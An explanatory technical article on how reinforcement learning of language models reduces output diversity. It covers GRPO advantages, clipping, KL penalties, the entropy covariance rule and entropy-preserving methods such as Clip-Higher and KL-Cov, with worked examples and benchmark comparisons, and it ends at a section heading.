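# Entropy bonuses, length normalisation and repetition penalties in reinforcement learning of language models

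## What reward maximisation does to a language model

A large language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. After a model has learned from a large body of text, developers usually train it further with reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, each answer receives a numerical score called the reward, and an optimiser changes the model to make high-scoring answers more probable. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward comes from a reward model, a second network that predicts which answers people prefer. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), it comes from a program that compares the answer with a known solution or runs the code.

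Either kind of training can damage the model while raising the score. Answers to the same question can become nearly identical, get stuck repeating a phrase, or grow until they reach the token limit. Developers use three kinds of regulariser to counter these problems. An entropy bonus adds a term that grows with the uncertainty of the model's predictions, which helps keep alternatives probable enough to be sampled. Length normalisation divides the training signal by some measure of length to control how much long and short answers count. Repetition penalties lower the reward of an answer, or the score of a candidate token during generation, when a word sequence repeats.

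### From a prompt to an update

The *policy* is the language model seen as a rule that gives each possible next token a probability. A *rollout* is a complete response sampled from the policy during training. For a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ of $T$ tokens, the probability of the whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

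where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters and $y_{<t}$ for the tokens before position $t$.

Most of the recent experiments use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) or a close relative of it. The Chinese company DeepSeek introduced the method in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). Suppose the prompt is a competition maths problem. The policy writes a group of $G=8$ responses, and a checker gives each a reward $R_i$ of 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. GRPO turns these rewards into *advantages*, which measure how much better or worse a response did than the others to the same prompt:

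$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

Every token in a response gets that response's advantage. An older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), estimates the expected reward with a second network about as large as the policy. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead, so it doesn't need that network.

Dividing by the standard deviation gives rare outcomes more weight. When four of eight responses are correct, each correct response gets an advantage of +1 and each incorrect one gets −1. *Reward Budgeting Reduces Premature Convergence in Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (Jia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tabulates the values when only one is correct: +2.65 for the success and −0.38 for each failure. If all eight are correct or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero, and *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) notes that the group then contributes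 no gradient except through the KL penalty, a separate term explained below.

The update itself needs one correction. Developers often take several optimiser steps on the same batch of responses, and after the first step the policy is no longer the one that wrote them. GRPO therefore multiplies each token's advantage by an *importance ratio*, the token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that sampled it:

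$$\rho_{i,t}=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_{i,t}\mid x,y_{i,<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_{i,t}\mid x,y_{i,<t})}$$

*Clipping* then limits how far one batch can move a token's probability. A token with a positive advantage stops receiving a gradient once its probability rises above $1+\varepsilon$ times the old value, as does a token with a negative advantage once its probability falls below $1-\varepsilon$ times the old value. *DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, illustrates the effect at the usual setting of $\varepsilon=0.2$. With a positive advantage, a token at probability 0.01 loses its gradient above 0.012, while a token at 0.9 can never reach its limit of 1.08. DAPO raises $\varepsilon$ to 0.28 for the upper limit and takes 16 optimiser steps per batch. The DeepSeekMath run took only one step per batch, so the ratio of new to old probability was always 1 and clipping had no effect.

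Put together, the objective that the optimiser maximises is

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{G}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i} w_{i,t}\Big(\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\varepsilon_{\text{low}},1+\varepsilon_{\text{high}})A_i\big)-\beta\,k_{i,t}\Big)\right]$$

Here $T_i$ is the length of response $i$, and $\beta\,k_{i,t}$ is the KL penalty on one token. We leave the token weight $w_{i,t}$ unspecified for now because published methods choose it differently, and the choice matters for length. While the ratio is 1, the gradient of the reward part is the sum of $w_{i,t}A_i\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_{i,t}\mid x,y_{i,<t})$ over all tokens. Each term pushes the probability of its sampled token up or down, scaled by the weight times the advantage.

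### Token entropy and sequence entropy

Entropy measures how spread out a probability distribution is. At position $t$ of a response, the entropy of the next-token distribution over the vocabulary $V$ is

$$h_t=-\sum_{v\in V}\pi_\theta(v\mid x,y_{<t})\log\pi_\theta(v\mid x,y_{<t})$$

Two equally likely tokens give $\log 2\approx 0.69$ (with natural logarithms), and a split of 0.99 to 0.01 gives about 0.06. *Token entropy* is the average of this quantity over positions and over sampled responses. *Sequence entropy* is the entropy of the distribution over complete responses:

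$$H_{\text{tok}}=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}h_t\right],\qquad H_{\text{seq}}=-\sum_{y}\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}h_t\right]$$

Training dashboards normally plot token entropy and label it "entropy". Yu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, insist on distinguishing it from sequence entropy. The two can move in opposite directions. If training lengthens responses from 200 to 2,000 tokens and halves their average token entropy from 0.1 to 0.05, sequence entropy rises from 20 to 100. A policy that picks between two quite different proofs with even odds on its first token, then writes 999 tokens with no uncertainty, has an average token entropy of 0.0007. If it lost one of the proofs, the change would be too small to see on the dashboard.

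Sequence entropy also splits exactly by outcome. With $p$ the probability of a correct response and $h_b(p)$ the entropy of the right-or-wrong outcome itself,

$$H_{\text{seq}}=h_b(p)+p\,H_{\text{correct}}+(1-p)\,H_{\text{wrong}}$$

Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms*, trained a small model from Qwen, Alibaba's family of open models, on maths problems and found that wrong responses usually had several times the entropy of correct ones. Entropy can therefore fall simply because the model makes fewer mistakes. For example, if wrong responses have an entropy of 60 and correct ones 20, raising accuracy from 30% to 80% lowers sequence entropy from about 49 to about 29 without changing the spread among correct responses.

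### Four things called collapse

Papers in this field use the word "collapse" for at least four different failures, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

*Entropy collapse* usually means that next-token probabilities concentrate and token entropy falls to a low level while reward could still improve. The DAPO team saw this in their early runs. Entropy dropped quickly, the responses in some groups were nearly identical, and plain GRPO on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model stalled at 30 points on AIME 2024, a set of competition problems on which DeepSeek had reported 47 with the same base model. Low entropy is not harmful in itself, though. Yu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with GTPO, a GRPO variant that drove token entropy close to zero within the first quarter of training, and the model still finished at 71.0% on the MATH500 benchmark, up from 36.0% before training.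 Jia and colleagues use the term "premature convergence" instead, because a low-entropy policy may be confident and correct.

A policy can also lose distinct correct solutions. The usual symptom is that average accuracy over single attempts rises while pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds, falls. *The Choice of Divergence* (2026) describes this pattern as frequent in RLVR. Yu and colleagues measure the loss more directly. They sort valid correct responses by solution strategy, take the entropy of the distribution over strategies, and exponentiate it to get an effective number of strategies. Four equally common strategies give an effective number of 4, but if one accounts for 85% of the responses and the other three for 5% each, the effective number is 1.8. Across six training methods at two model sizes, the trained models kept between 83.7% and 99.9%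 of their initial effective number, a modest loss, though the study used only one random seed and one model family.

Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, report a much more severe effect. In their runs on Qwen and Microsoft's Phi models, accuracy rose for a while and then plummeted under GRPO, two of its successors, and GRPO with a KL penalty. They also call this drop "collapse", and attribute it to the policy having narrowed to a single strategy.

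In a repetition loop, a single response cycles through the same words until it ends or reaches the length limit. Eight responses may each loop on a different phrase, so a group can look varied even when every response in it is useless. The *DAPO* report mentions that repeated words and gibberish are common in overlong samples.

Finally, responses can become too long or too short. In the same DAPO experiments, response length and token entropy rose together in a way the team considered unhealthy, until they changed the weighting of tokens. In one of Yu and colleagues' runs, MATH500 accuracy fell from 60.8% to 0.2% between training steps 3,600 and 4,000. Responses had grown to the token limit, and the share that contained a final answer in the required box dropped from 95.2% to 1.0%. Because nearly every response in every group failed, most advantages were zero and the model had little signal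 to recover from. Responses can also become too short to include the working that a hard problem needs.

### The KL penalty and the policy it aims at

The older safeguard against all of this is to charge the policy for moving away from a fixed *reference model*, usually the model as it stood before reinforcement learning. The charge is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$\text{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

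which is zero when the two agree and grows as the policy gives high probability to responses that were improbable under the reference. A coefficient $\beta$ sets the price. PPO as used in RLHF subtracts the penalty from the reward at each token. GRPO puts it in the objective directly, as the term $k_{i,t}$ above, which it estimates from the sampled token as $u-\log u-1$, with $u$ the token's probability under the reference divided by its probability under the policy. DeepSeekMath set $\beta$ to 0.04.

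According to *Lecture 10* of Lambert's course on post-training, the first RLHF paper on language models used a controller to adjust the coefficient $\beta$ during training rather than keeping it constant. The controller compared the measured KL divergence with a chosen target. If the divergence was at least 20% above the target, $\beta$ increased by 2% at that step, and it decreased similarly when the divergence was too low.

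For a given reward and a given $\beta$, one can solve for the policy that maximises expected reward minus the penalty. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) has the short derivation. For a single prompt, add a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ for the constraint that the probabilities sum to one, and set the derivative with respect to $\pi(y)$ to zero:

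$$R(y)-\beta\left(\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}+1\right)+\lambda=0$$

Solving for $\pi(y)$ gives

$$\pi^*(y)\ \propto\ \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{R(y)}{\beta}\right)$$

So the ideal policy is the reference policy with each response's probability multiplied by a factor that depends only on its reward.

If a prompt has three possible answers, two of them correct, and $\beta=0.5$, the factor is $e^{1/0.5}=e^2\approx 7.39$ for a correct answer and 1 for a wrong one.

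| Answer | Reference probability | Reward | Probability × factor | Ideal policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct A | 0.6 | 1 | 4.43 | 0.66 |
| Correct B | 0.3 | 1 | 2.22 | 0.33 |
| Wrong | 0.1 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.01 |

The wrong answer nearly disappears, while A and B keep the two-to-one ratio they have in the reference model. A smaller $\beta$ would lower the wrong answer's probability further without changing that ratio, even in the limit as $\beta$ goes to zero.

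The KL penalty discourages moving probability away from B. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) splits the KL divergence into three parts: the change in accuracy, rearrangement among the correct answers and rearrangement among the wrong ones. If a policy moved all of B's probability onto A, its accuracy would stay at 98.5%, but its KL divergence would rise from 0.06 to 0.46 and its score on the objective would fall from 0.95 to 0.75. The entire increase in divergence would come from rearrangement among the correct answers. The ideal target gives no reason to abandon B, so if B disappears in practice, something else must be the cause.

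The KL divergence from the ideal policy reaches its minimum of zero only when the trained policy equals the ideal one, which includes both A and B. A policy would have to drop one of them only if it could not represent the ideal policy. The popular "mode seeking" explanation therefore does not help here. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) uses that term for the KL divergence in this direction, meaning that a policy can settle on one high-probability region and ignore the others. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar point, that the number of solutions that survive depends mainly on the size of the penalty, the reward differences and the reference probabilities.

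They nevertheless conclude that the objective itself is to blame. This is right for graded rewards, the usual case in RLHF. If B scores 0.9 instead of 1, the odds of A over B at $\beta=0.5$ rise from 2 to about 2.4, which is harmless. At $\beta=0.01$ they rise to about 44,000, so the target distribution itself gives B almost no probability. When rewards are equal, the criticism is instead that a correct answer that was rare under the reference stays just as rare relative to the common ones, whatever the value of $\beta$. That is a fair criticism of an objective meant to produce variety, but it doesn't explain how a policy loses variety it already had.

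### How a correct answer can still disappear

Many recent recipes have no KL penalty. *DAPO* drops it because a model learning to write long chains of reasoning has to move far from where it began. Lambert reports that GLM-5 and the recent Kimi models, all large Chinese open models, also train without one. In his own agent-training project, a small penalty made collapse less severe but lowered the reward, and the final recipe left it out. With $\beta=0$ and rewards of 1 or 0, every way of dividing the probability between A and B earns the same expected reward, so whether the model keeps producing B depends on the path the optimiser takes.

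Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, follow that path in a stripped-down model, where each answer has one adjustable score, a softmax turns scores into probabilities, and gradient ascent maximises expected reward. They show that

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_A}{p_B}=p_A a_A-p_B a_B$$

where $a$ is an answer's reward minus the current average (no division by the standard deviation this time). In the example the average reward starts at 0.9, so A and B both have an advantage of 0.1. The right-hand side is $0.06-0.03=0.03$. It is positive, so A gains on B although the two are equally correct, simply because the policy samples A more often. The next section's covariance account of falling entropy describes a related feedback at the level of single tokens.

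Sinha and colleagues call the outcome inevitable and the growth exponential. "Exponential" overstates the speed for tied answers, because the advantage of a correct answer shrinks towards zero as the wrong answer becomes less likely, and this slows the drift. In their experiments on a two-dimensional grid with four equally good regions, a policy trained with GRPO still put most of its probability on one region, even with an entropy term in the objective. When they divided each reward by how often its outcome occurred in the group, the policy covered all four.

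The result also depends on the kind of step the optimiser takes. Huang and colleagues consider an idealised update that maximises reward while staying close to the current policy, and prove that it multiplies the probabilities of all equally rewarded responses by the same factor, so A and B keep their proportion. They attribute the loss of variety to sampling noise. A real update uses only a handful of responses. If B is missing from one group, A becomes slightly more likely, and the next group is sampled from a policy in which B is slightly rarer. These chance losses accumulate much as they do for a gene in a small population. In a test that gave every response the same reward, entropy fell even though the average update was zero. They also tried penalising only changes in the relative probabilities of correct responses. This preserved variety about as well as an ordinary KL penalty and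 allowed higher accuracy.

Huang, Xu and Li argue that even a fixed KL penalty cannot always preserve minority strategies. They apply the formula for the ideal policy to whole strategies, each with its own average reward, and these averages are seldom equal. If one strategy succeeds 90% of the time and another 80%, then at $\beta=0.01$ the better one's probability relative to the other grows by a factor of $e^{10}$, about 22,000. This calculation treats a strategy as a single action with a fixed success rate. If training can also remove the failures within each strategy, applying the formula to individual responses gives a much smaller shift, and two strategies that started out equally common end near 53% and 47%.

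## Why entropy falls during training

At each position, a language model computes a number called a logit, $z_v$, for every token $v$ in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, $p_v=e^{z_v}/\sum_u e^{z_u}$, and every training update changes these probabilities by changing the logits. Raising the logits of already likely tokens concentrates the distribution and lowers its entropy, while raising those of unlikely tokens spreads it out. *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (Cui, Zhang et al., 2025) turns this observation into a formula and uses it to explain why entropy drops so quickly in RLVR.

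### The covariance rule

Suppose an update changes each logit by a small amount $\Delta z_v$. Adding the same amount to every logit would change nothing, so a token gains probability only if its logit rises by more than the average:

$$\Delta p_v\approx p_v\big(\Delta z_v-\overline{\Delta z}\big),\qquad \overline{\Delta z}=\sum_u p_u\,\Delta z_u$$

The entropy $h=-\sum_v p_v\log p_v$ then changes by $-\sum_v \Delta p_v(\log p_v+1)$. The changes in probability sum to zero, which removes the $+1$, and what remains is a covariance:

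$$\Delta h\approx-\sum_v p_v\big(\Delta z_v-\overline{\Delta z}\big)\log p_v=-\operatorname{Cov}_{v\sim p}\big(\log p_v,\ \Delta z_v\big)$$

Three tokens with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 have an entropy of 0.802 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Raising the first logit by 0.1 changes the probabilities to about 0.721, 0.186 and 0.093, and entropy falls to 0.770. The rule gives a fall of 0.031, close to the true 0.032. Raising the third logit by 0.1 instead increases entropy by about 0.015. When only one logit changes, the rule reduces to $-p_v(\log p_v+h)\,\Delta z_v$, which changes sign at $p_v=e^{-h}$. That threshold is 0.45 in this example, so only the first token lowers entropy when its logit rises.

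To see which logits reinforcement learning raises, consider one sampled token $v$ with advantage $A$. A gradient step changes its logit in proportion to $(1-p_v)A$ and every other logit $u$ in proportion to $-p_uA$. Averaged over all the tokens that the policy might have sampled, with learning rate $\eta$ and an average advantage of zero, the change is

$$\Delta z_v=\eta\,p_v A_v,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \Delta h\approx-\eta\,\operatorname{Cov}\big(\log p_v,\ p_vA_v\big)$$

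Entropy therefore falls when likely tokens tend to have high advantages. If the first two tokens in the example lead to correct answers and the third to a wrong one, the average reward is 0.9, and the calculation is as follows.

| Token | Probability | Advantage | Logit change, in units of $\eta$ | Effect on entropy, in units of $\eta$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (correct) | 0.7 | +0.1 | +0.07 | −0.0218 |
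| Second (correct) | 0.2 | +0.1 | +0.02 | +0.0032 |
| Third (wrong) | 0.1 | −0.9 | −0.09 | −0.0135 |

The total is about −0.032. Part of the fall comes from suppressing the wrong token, which is intended. The larger part comes from the first token, whose logit rises 3.5 times as fast as the second's, although both are equally correct, because the policy samples it 3.5 times as often and so gives it 3.5 times as much credit. This makes the first token even more likely, and its lead grows in the next batch. This is the token-level form of the drift from answer B to answer A that Sinha and colleagues derived.

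The loop depends on the type of update. A natural policy gradient, which rescales each step by its effect on the output distribution, gives $\Delta z_v=\eta A_v$ without the factor $p_v$. It keeps the ratio between the correct tokens' probabilities constant, as the idealised update of Huang and colleagues does, so entropy would level off near 0.53 nats as the wrong token's probability approached zero. Language-model training rarely uses natural gradients because they take a lot of computation.

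An update can also raise entropy. If only the third token leads to a correct answer, all the advantages in the table change sign and entropy rises by the same 0.032. This increase is temporary, because once the third token has become the likely one, rewarding it lowers entropy again. A pretrained model's most likely tokens are right often enough that updates that lower entropy are much more common.

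Cui and colleagues checked the rule on Qwen2.5-7B, in a GRPO run without clipping. They treated each whole response as a single action and plotted the covariance beside the fall in entropy at each step. Both were large at first and shrank in a similar way, and the covariance stayed positive throughout. It was larger on easy prompts, where the model's high-probability answers are usually right.

Yu and colleagues ran a closer numerical check on 44 pairs of neighbouring checkpoints from 11 training runs. The covariance gave the correct direction of entropy change in 42 pairs, with a median error of 12.7% in the size. Because they used the actual logit changes, the result confirms that the approximation holds over the distance between checkpoints, but it does not test whether the advantages caused those changes.

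The derivation also assumes that the logits in each context can be adjusted separately, but a real network shares its parameters across contexts. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that entropy fell on prompts as well as on responses, and faster on prompts from the training domain than on others. Because the policy gradient acts only on response tokens, shared parameters are the natural explanation for the fall on prompts.

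### A curve from entropy to score

Cui and colleagues also claim that the fall in entropy predicts how good the model will get. They trained 11 base models from the Qwen2.5, Mistral, Llama and DeepSeek-Math families, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, on maths and coding problems. They used no entropy bonus or KL penalty. Entropy dropped towards zero in every run while validation scores rose and levelled off. On average, 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in score came in the first 200 of 2,400 gradient steps. By step 800, the figures were 94% and 93%.

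For each model, a curve with two coefficients fitted the relation between entropy $H$ and validation score $R$:

$$R=-a\,e^{H}+b$$

*The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* relates accuracy $R$ to policy entropy $H$ by $R=-ae^{H}+b$ and treats the value at zero entropy, $R=b-a$, as a ceiling. With made-up coefficients of $a=0.4$ and $b=0.9$, a policy would score 0.24 at an entropy of 0.5 and 0.46 at an entropy of 0.1, and it could never exceed 0.5. On this view, the model gains accuracy by giving up entropy, and it stops improving when its entropy reaches zero.

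The curve's coefficients for Qwen2.5-7B barely changed with the reinforcement learning algorithm, but they did change with the training data. Within the Qwen2.5 family, they varied smoothly with the logarithm of model size. Cui and colleagues also fitted the curve to only the first 36 steps of the Qwen2.5 runs and predicted scores over the next 200, with an average error of 0.9 percentage points in maths and 1.2 in coding. Because the curve converts an entropy into a score, forecasting the score at a later step requires either knowing the entropy at that step or assuming that entropy reaches zero.

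Jia and colleagues argue that averaging makes the link look stronger than it is. Cui and colleagues' summary plot averages 11 runs, and Jia and colleagues got a similarly striking plot by averaging 12 of their own. When they plotted five training methods separately, entropy followed quite different paths for each.

This objection weakens the summary plot more than the fitted curves, which Cui and colleagues drew for one model at a time. But within a run, entropy and accuracy both move mostly in one direction and then flatten, and a smooth function with two free coefficients will fit many such pairs whether or not one causes the other. Cui and colleagues say the relation may not be universal, because projects that used other models, or responses written by a different policy, saw other entropy patterns. They also raised scores above their GRPO baseline by changing the update, so the ceiling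 is at most a property of a particular recipe.

### How clipping moves entropy

The covariance rule assumes that every token's gradient counts, but clipping removes some of these gradients, and does so unevenly. *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR from a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2026) sorts updates into four cases and puts the line between likely and rare tokens at roughly $p=e^{-h}$.

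| | Likely token | Rare token |
|---|---|---|
| Positive advantage | Entropy falls | Entropy rises |
| Negative advantage | Entropy rises | Entropy falls |

Entropy moved in these directions in training runs that isolated each case in turn. Probabilities above 0.7 counted as likely, and those below 0.3 counted as rare.

Clipping mostly removes updates that would have raised entropy by making rare but successful tokens more likely. Rare tokens reach the upper clipping limit easily, while very likely ones never do. *DAPO* reports that the tokens clipped at this limit during training had an average probability below 0.2.

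The lower limit mainly protects rare tokens that did badly. A token with probability 0.01 loses a fifth of it when its logit drops by 0.23, whereas a token with probability 0.9 needs a drop of 1.25. Once the gradient stops, training no longer pushes the rare token towards zero, which helps to keep entropy up.

Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*, separate the two effects algebraically. Let $s_v=-\log p_v-h$, which is positive for tokens rarer than $e^{-h}$. For a natural-gradient step, and leaving out a factor for how often the policy reaches the position, the change in entropy is

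$$\Delta h\approx\eta\Big(\mathbb{E}[A\,s]+\mathbb{E}\big[\max(-A,0)\,s\,\mathbf{1}_{\text{low}}\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[\max(A,0)\,s\,\mathbf{1}_{\text{high}}\big]\Big)$$

Here $\mathbf{1}_{\text{low}}$ is 1 for tokens whose probability has fallen past the lower limit and 0 otherwise, and $\mathbf{1}_{\text{high}}$ is 1 for tokens whose probability has risen past the upper limit and 0 otherwise. The first term is the covariance rule again. If the tokens beyond the limits are mostly rare, $s$ is positive for them, so the second term raises entropy and the third lowers it.

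That condition holds when a single token has most of the probability at most positions. During maths training of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the share of positions where the top token had a probability of at least 0.9 rose from 78% at the start to 92% after 360 steps. Park and colleagues also tried a network with freshly initialised weights, whose predictions are almost uniform. Clipping had no consistent effect on that network, and its entropy stayed roughly constant.

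Random rewards isolate the effect of clipping, because they make the first term zero on average. In runs on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with three random seeds, a tighter lower limit raised entropy and a tighter upper limit lowered it. With both limits at the standard 0.2, the upper limit had the larger effect, so entropy fell even though the rewards contained no information. Entropy also fell in Llama and Olmo models trained with random rewards.

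Park and colleagues suggest that this drop in entropy may explain earlier reports of models improving when trained on random rewards. But entropy fell in all three model families, while those improvements appeared mainly in Qwen models, so lower entropy alone is not enough to produce them.

Park and colleagues measured how clipping changes entropy in a single update with true rewards. They gave copies of a Qwen2.5-3B model the same first step with AdamW, the standard optimiser for language models, and varied only the clipping in the second step. Clipping at the lower limit raised entropy by 0.0005 to 0.0006 nats, and clipping at the upper limit lowered it by about 0.0015 nats. Unlike the formula, this experiment includes the effects of shared parameters and optimiser state.

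Over a full run with true rewards, removing the upper clipping limit slowed the fall in entropy but did not prevent it, because the reward term still lowered entropy. Training with a single step per batch, where clipping never acts, would therefore not prevent the fall either.

The same group then trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct three times with each of three settings and averaged over four maths benchmarks.

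| Clipping | Pass@32 | Avg@32 |
|---|---|---|
| Both limits at 0.2 | 53.5 ± 2.7 | 38.0 ± 1.0 |
| Lower limit off | 50.2 ± 4.7 | 35.6 ± 1.8 |
| Upper limit off | 58.5 ± 2.6 | 38.2 ± 3.1 |

Removing the upper limit helped the model solve more problems in at least one of 32 attempts (pass@32), with hardly any change in average accuracy. But the standard deviation of average accuracy on MATH500 between runs was 11 points, compared with 2 with both limits in place. Across a grid of 15 settings on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, settings with higher entropy likewise had higher pass@32, but average accuracy showed no clear trend.

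### Changing the update instead of adding a bonus

An entropy bonus would counteract the fall in entropy by rewarding uncertainty directly. Cui and colleagues found an ordinary bonus hard to tune. Several remedies instead change which tokens receive a gradient.

The simplest remedy is DAPO's "Clip-Higher", which raises the upper limit from 1.2 to 1.28. The difference is small in one batch but compounds. A token that starts with a probability of 0.01 and rises exactly to the limit in each of ten successive batches reaches 0.062 under the old limit and 0.118 under the new one. The DAPO team left the lower limit unchanged because loosening it would let training push the probabilities of rare tokens towards zero. The results of Park and colleagues support that choice.

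Entropy stayed higher after the change, and the score on AIME 2024 rose from 36 to 38. The team added its techniques one at a time, and it added this one to a version of GRPO that already ignored responses cut off at the length limit, so the two-point gain may depend on the order.

A higher limit for all tokens also gives some fairly likely tokens more room to grow. Chen and colleagues therefore make the limit depend on the token's current probability, for example as $\varepsilon(p)=\beta+\alpha p$ with a negative $\alpha$ (here $\beta$ is just a constant, not the KL coefficient). This caps the new probability at

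$$p_{\text{new}}\le\frac{1+\beta}{1-\alpha\,p_{\text{old}}}\,p_{\text{old}}$$

With illustrative values of $\beta=0.3$ and $\alpha=-0.3$, a token with probability 0.01 can rise to 0.013, while one at 0.9 can rise only to 0.92. A fixed limit would not effectively cap the second token. In their experiments, an upper limit of this kind steadily raised entropy, and a lower one steadily reduced it. They then combined the two in schedules, one of which raises entropy during the first half of training and lowers it during the second.

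*Clip-Cov* and *KL-Cov*, both from Cui and colleagues, select tokens by their contribution to the covariance. For each token $y_i$ in a batch they compute

$$c_i=\big(\log p(y_i)-\overline{\log p}\big)\big(A_i-\overline{A}\big)$$

where the bars denote averages over the batch. A few tokens have extremely high values. In the first training step of Qwen2.5-7B the average of $c_i$ was 0.003, while the top 0.2% of tokens averaged 3.1. Those tokens alone contribute about twice the net covariance, and negative values elsewhere cancel the excess.

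Clip-Cov randomly picks tokens with $c_i$ between 1 and 5, up to 0.02% of the batch (200 tokens in a million), and removes their gradient. KL-Cov adds a KL penalty with a coefficient of 1 to the tokens with the highest $c_i$ (the top 0.2% for the 7B model and the top 0.02% for the 32B model). This penalty measures distance from the policy that sampled the batch, not from a fixed reference model.

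The extreme covariance values come from very rare tokens in failed responses, not from confident tokens in correct answers. A log-probability cannot exceed zero, so it can be above the batch average by only about the token entropy, which is normally well below 1 nat. The largest possible advantage in a group of eight is 2.65, so a covariance value of 5 requires both factors to be negative. Yu and colleagues point out that pushing down rare tokens also sharpens a distribution. KL-Cov in particular therefore acts much like the lower clipping limit, by shielding rare tokens in failed responses from further suppression.

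Cui and colleagues compared the methods on seven maths benchmarks, with eight responses per prompt and eight updates per batch. The averages below are plain means of the seven published scores and differ from the paper's own averages by up to 1.3 points.

| Method | 7B, average | 32B, average | 32B, AIME 2024 | 32B, AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 39.1 | 45.2 | 21.8 | 16.2 |
| Clip-Higher | 39.8 | 46.5 | 35.6 | 22.3 |
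| Clip-Cov | 41.7 | 50.6 | 32.3 | 22.7 |
| KL-Cov | 41.1 | 51.6 | 36.8 | 30.8 |

KL-Cov kept entropy at more than ten times the level where plain GRPO flattened out, and responses grew longer. Clip-Higher also raised entropy and helped early on, but its runs later became unstable and scores fell. Removing more tokens in Clip-Cov or using a larger coefficient in KL-Cov raised entropy, and KL-Cov's curves were steadier than Clip-Cov's. The team could not identify a best level of entropy. verl's *Recipe* (2025), a documentation page for the open-source training library they built on, has scripts for running KL-Cov at both model sizes.

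Later comparisons by other groups are less favourable to KL-Cov and Clip-Cov. Jia and colleagues tested both methods as additions to DAPO. On Qwen3-8B, plain DAPO averaged 61.9%, KL-Cov 61.1% and Clip-Cov 58.0%. On Llama3.2-3B-Instruct, where they measured pass@8, KL-Cov scored 25.1%, plain DAPO 24.0% and Clip-Cov 23.3%.

Yu and colleagues found that the ranking of the methods changed with model size. At 3 billion parameters, Clip-Cov had the best average across five benchmarks (27.8%, against 24.4% for GRPO), while KL-Cov scored below GRPO at 23.4%. At 7 billion, KL-Cov led with 35.7%, against 31.7% for GRPO, while Clip-Cov reached 28.6% at a checkpoint saved before its run failed. These were single runs with one answer per question, and each AIME set has only 30 questions, so one extra correct answer raises the score on that set by 3.3 points. Neither comparison used a model above 8 billion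 parameters, so they did not test the large gains that Cui and colleagues reported at 32 billion.

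## How an entropy bonus works and why a fixed one is hard to set

An entropy bonus adds the policy's entropy, multiplied by a coefficient $\alpha$, to the quantity that training maximises. Williams and Peng (1991) tried an early version in *Function Optimization using Connectionist Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*. Their variant of REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient algorithm, maximised entropy along with reward and did especially well on hierarchically organised tasks.

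The game-playing algorithm A3C used the same term. According to *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2016), it improved exploration by discouraging the policy from settling early on a mediocre fixed behaviour. For an action $a_t$ in state $s_t$, the gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\,\big(R_t-V(s_t)\big)+\alpha\,\nabla_\theta h(s_t)$$

where $R_t$ is the reward collected from step $t$ onwards, $V(s_t)$ is a network's estimate of that reward, and $h(s_t)$ is the entropy of the action distribution. PPO kept the bonus. *Beyond Softmax* (2025) writes out the full PPO objective as the clipped reward term, minus the error of the value network, plus the entropy times a coefficient.

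*Soft Actor-Critic* (Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) made entropy part of the objective, so that the best policy does its task with as much randomness as the reward allows. As the entropy coefficient goes to zero, the objective becomes the ordinary one. The algorithm achieved the best results of its time on a range of continuous-control benchmarks. Its performance also varied little between random seeds, whereas large variation had been a common problem.

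These tasks are small compared with writing text. An Atari game has around ten actions, so the entropy of one step is at most $\log 10\approx 2.3$ nats, and a random move usually leaves the game playable. A Qwen2.5 model chooses among 152,064 tokens, which allows up to 11.9 nats per step, and nearly all of them would be nonsense at any given position. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) reports strong results both with and without a bonus and describes its role in language-model training as unclear.

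### A term in the loss or a term in the reward

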